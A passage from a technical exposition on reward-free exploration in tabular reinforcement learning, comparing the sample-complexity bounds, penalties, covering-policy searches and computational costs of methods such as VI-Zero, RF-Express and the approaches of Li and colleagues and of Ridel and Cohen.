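For example, suppose going left from the start leads to one state, going right leads to one of nine states with equal probability, and each of these ten states offers two actions. There are 22 combinations of state, action and step. The ideal policy goes left with probability 3/22 and right with probability 19/22, since there is more to learn on the right. The ratios then add up to 22 for both a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right. If the agent explored at random, they would add up to 6 and 38 respectively, so its data would be much weaker for policies that go right.

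Jin and colleagues guarantee that each ratio is at most 2SAH. A policy with one fixed action per state and step has up to SH non-zero ratios, so their sum could be as large as 2S²AH². The coverage inequality is stronger because it bounds the sum directly.

### From coverage to accurate values

Suppose the agent plays the ideal policy for K episodes. It then takes action a in state s at step h about K·μₕ*(s,a) times. For a fixed value function, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of order H/√(Kμ*) there. Adding these errors along the path of a policy π and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

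Σ μ^π · H/√(Kμ*) ≤ H · √(Σ μ^π) · √(Σ μ^π/(Kμ*)) ≤ H · √H · √(SAH/K)

The probabilities μ^π add up to H because there are H steps. The error is therefore at most of order √(H⁴SA/K), whichever policy π is. (Ridel and Cohen leave out the factor H for the range of the values in their sketch of this calculation, and so arrive at H²SA/ε² episodes.)

As in the single-reward case, replacing the range H with the standard deviation of the next-step value saves a factor of H, so H³SA/ε² episodes are enough.

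VI-Zero cannot make this replacement because it needs its error bounds during exploration, before the agent receives the reward function. The covering policy depends only on how often policies visit each state. The agent uses variances after exploration, when it can compute them from the reward function.

### Planning with penalties

This calculation assumes a value function that does not depend on the data, but the planner chooses its policy from the data. Li and colleagues and Ridel and Cohen handle this with pessimistic planning, which treats each uncertain quantity as if it had the lowest value the data still allow. Working backwards from the last step, the planner computes

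estimated Qₕ(s,a) = the larger of 0 and [rₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) · estimated Vₕ₊₁(s′) − penalty]

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the penalty is the smaller of H and √(variance/n) + H/n, where n is the number of visits and the variance is that of the estimated next-step value.

In the four-state environment, the agent can enter C at step 2, or wait and enter it at step 3. Reaching G is worth 2 either way, because the rewards come only at steps 5 and 6. Suppose going left at step 2 led to G in four of five visits, and going right at step 3 led there in 7,000 of 10,000. The plain estimates are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so an ordinary planner would enter C at step 2 and go left, which is really worth only 1. Subtracting a simplified penalty of 2/√n, where n is the number of visits, lowers the estimates to 0.71 and 1.38, so the planner waits once and goes right at step 3.

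If the penalties are large enough, the planner's estimates never exceed the true value of the policy it returns. The loss of this policy is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path of the optimal policy. The optimal policy does not depend on the data, and the coverage inequality limits its penalties. Having little data on other actions does not affect this bound.

The penalty must also cover the sampling error for an estimated value function, and that function depends on the data. This dependence invalidates a step in UCBZero's proof. Both methods avoid the problem by discarding some data so that the transitions recorded at different steps are independent. The value estimate for step h + 1 then uses only transitions from step h + 1 onward, so Bernstein's inequality applies to it at step h without an extra factor of S.

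A union bound over N reward functions adds log N. To cover all reward functions at once, the planner has to put a factor of S under the square root in the penalty, which raises the leading term to H³S²A/ε².

Li and colleagues point out that pessimistic planning from a given data set achieves the optimal rate for every ε. The large low-order terms of these methods come from the search for the covering policy.

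### Estimating the visits of every policy

The agent cannot compute the ideal policy directly because it does not know the transition probabilities. Li and colleagues estimate them one step at a time:

1. Use the estimated transitions of the earlier steps to predict how often any policy visits each state and action at step h.
2. Find a mixture of policies with good coverage at step h, play it for B episodes and estimate the transitions at that step.
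3. After the last step, find a mixture with good coverage of all steps together, and play it for K episodes to collect the data for planning.

To find each mixture, the agent uses a Frank–Wolfe procedure, which improves a mixture by adding one policy at a time. In each round, it gives every combination a reward of 1 divided by its current probability in the mixture, with a small constant added to the probability to avoid dividing by zero. It then computes the best policy for this reward and adds it with a small weight. For the final mixture, it stops when the best policy's total reward is at most about 2SAH, twice the limit in the coverage inequality. This takes on the order of SAH·log(KH) rounds.

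In the published procedure, each round is a backward calculation in the estimated model and needs no new episodes, although Ridel and Cohen describe it as a run of a separate learning algorithm. The search needs many episodes because the predicted visits have to be accurate for every policy. The agent sets an estimated transition to zero unless that transition has on the order of (SAH)³ visits, or 512 million in the example, before constants and logarithms.

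The theorem requires B to be at least of order √(H⁹S⁷A⁷K). With K = H³SA/ε², this bound is H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, the low-order term that Ridel and Cohen list for this method. But the agent plays B episodes for each of the H steps, so the term should be H⁷S⁴A⁴/ε.

The theorem also requires B to be at most KH. Both conditions can hold only if K is at least of order (SAH)⁷, even when ε is large. In the example, this is about 2 × 10²⁰ episodes.

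### One run with changing rewards

Ridel and Cohen replace this search with T episodes of a single online-learning algorithm. Before each episode, every combination of state, action and step gets a reward of

1/(c + n)

where n is its number of visits so far and c is a constant. Online learning deals with rewards that change from episode to episode. It guarantees that the agent earns nearly as much in total as the best fixed policy would have earned on the same sequence of rewards.

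The reward for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step shrinks roughly like 1/n after n visits, so the agent collects at most about log T from each and SAH·log T in total. Rewards are smallest at the end of the run, when n is about T times the combination's average visit probability μ̄, so a fixed policy π would have earned at least about Σ μ^π/μ̄ over the T episodes. If the agent's total is nearly as high as that of any fixed policy, this sum is at most of order SAH, up to logarithms. A random mixture of the agent's T policies then covers the environment almost as well as the ideal policy, although the agent never solves the log-barrier problem.

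The constant c keeps the rewards small, which limits the agent's disadvantage against the best fixed policy to order SAH. But c is large, about 96,000 in the example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and a reward falls by half only after that many visits. Like the method of Jin and colleagues, the analysis ignores combinations whose visit probabilities are below order ε/(SAH²). The run must be long enough for c/T to be small compared with this threshold. Since c is of order SH², T must be about H⁴S²A/ε.

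This method also uses optimism. The online algorithm chooses the policy together with the transition probabilities, from among all those compatible with the data. EULER is also an optimistic algorithm, so methods that design a covering policy may use optimism to find it.

### How small must ε be?

The table shows where the leading term overtakes the low-order term for S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

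| Method | Reward functions | Leading term | Low-order term | Leading term is larger for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-Zero | N | H⁴SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε | 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | N | H³SA/ε² | H⁷S⁴A⁴/ε | 0.0000000002 |
| Ridel and Cohen | N | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε | 0.005 |
| Jin and colleagues | All | H⁵S²A/ε² | H⁷S⁴A/ε | 0.000025 |
| Ridel and Cohen | All | H³S²A/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε | 0.1 |

With the smaller low-order term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, the threshold for Li and colleagues would be 0.000000002. Their optimal rate has no practical relevance in this example with either threshold. At the lower of the two thresholds, the leading term alone is about 2 × 10²⁴ episodes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many episodes before the optimal rate applies, and they leave open whether a better design could achieve that rate for all ε.

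At its threshold of ε = 0.005, Ridel and Cohen's method needs 6.4 billion episodes, half from each term of its bound. This ε is only 0.05 per cent of the highest possible reward, although they argue that the method makes exploration practical at moderate accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the two terms add up to 168 million episodes, compared with 96 million for VI-Zero. The two methods' totals are equal at ε = 1/S, which is 0.05 here. For larger ε, VI-Zero has the smaller bound despite its extra factor of H.

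Logarithmic factors further favour VI-Zero. Ridel and Cohen's bound contains the cube of a logarithm that is about 12 in the example, which raises their total at ε = 0.1 to about 290 billion. VI-Zero's formula gives 30 billion for 1,000 tasks, and with H = 10 it stays below theirs for every ε up to 1. A tighter analysis might remove some of these logarithms.

When the guarantee must cover all reward functions, the bound for RF-Express has the same leading term as the bounds for both covering-policy methods and no low-order term with a higher power of S. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that their bound is looser in this case.

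### Memory, computation and stopping

Not counting the recorded episodes, UCBZero needs the least memory during exploration because it keeps no model. In the example, it stores 800 numbers, while a model takes about 16,000. Ridel and Cohen's method must also store the policies from its T episodes, or at least the ones it will play again, because averaging their action probabilities in each state would not reproduce their average visits.

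The differences in computation are larger. After each episode, the method of Ridel and Cohen solves an optimisation problem with about 16,000 variables. They estimate that a standard solver needs on the order of S⁶A³H³ operations, or 4 × 10¹² in the example, although a reformulation is faster. One backward calculation in RF-UCRL takes about 16,000 multiplications. The computing time of Li and colleagues' method grows almost in proportion to the amount of data once ε is small enough.

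The covering-policy methods also fix the number of episodes in advance, so they cannot stop early as RF-UCRL and RF-Express can. The Frank–Wolfe stopping rule ends a calculation but does not reduce the number of episodes.

On the other hand, a fixed covering policy makes it easier to add reward functions later. UCBZero and VI-Zero need N before exploration begins. In the method of Ridel and Cohen, N affects only the number of episodes played with the finished policy and the penalties in planning. If N grows, the agent can keep the policy and collect more data, provided the new reward functions do not depend on the old data. Because the policy no longer changes, many copies of the agent can also play it at the same time.

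Both covering-policy methods assume that the agent receives each reward function in full. UCBZero and VI-Zero also work with sampled rewards.

### Can a bonus-based method reach the same rate?

No method that explores with bonuses appears to have a proven leading term of H³SA·log N/ε² when the rewards are hidden. UCBZero's stated bound has a factor of H⁵, and VI-Zero's has H⁴. In September 2026, Chen and Zhang still named Ridel and Cohen's bound as the latest improvement for a fixed class of reward functions.

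MVP is an optimistic method and is optimal for any number of episodes when the agent sees the reward from the start, so optimism itself is not the obstacle. According to Chen and colleagues, the best model-free method (one that, like UCBZero, stores no transition model) is optimal only after a number of episodes of order SA times a power of H.

The ingredients for a better bonus exist. VI-Zero confines the extra factor of S to a part that shrinks as 1/n, and RF-Express replaces the unknown variances with their total over an episode. Combining the two suggests a bonus of order

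(H²·log N/ε + H²S)/n

Summing this bonus as in the analysis of RF-Express would give H³SA·log N/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors. The low-order term would be smaller than Ridel and Cohen's by a factor of H. To prove this, one would also have to show that the bonuses bound the error of the policy computed after exploration, whose value function and variances depend on the data.
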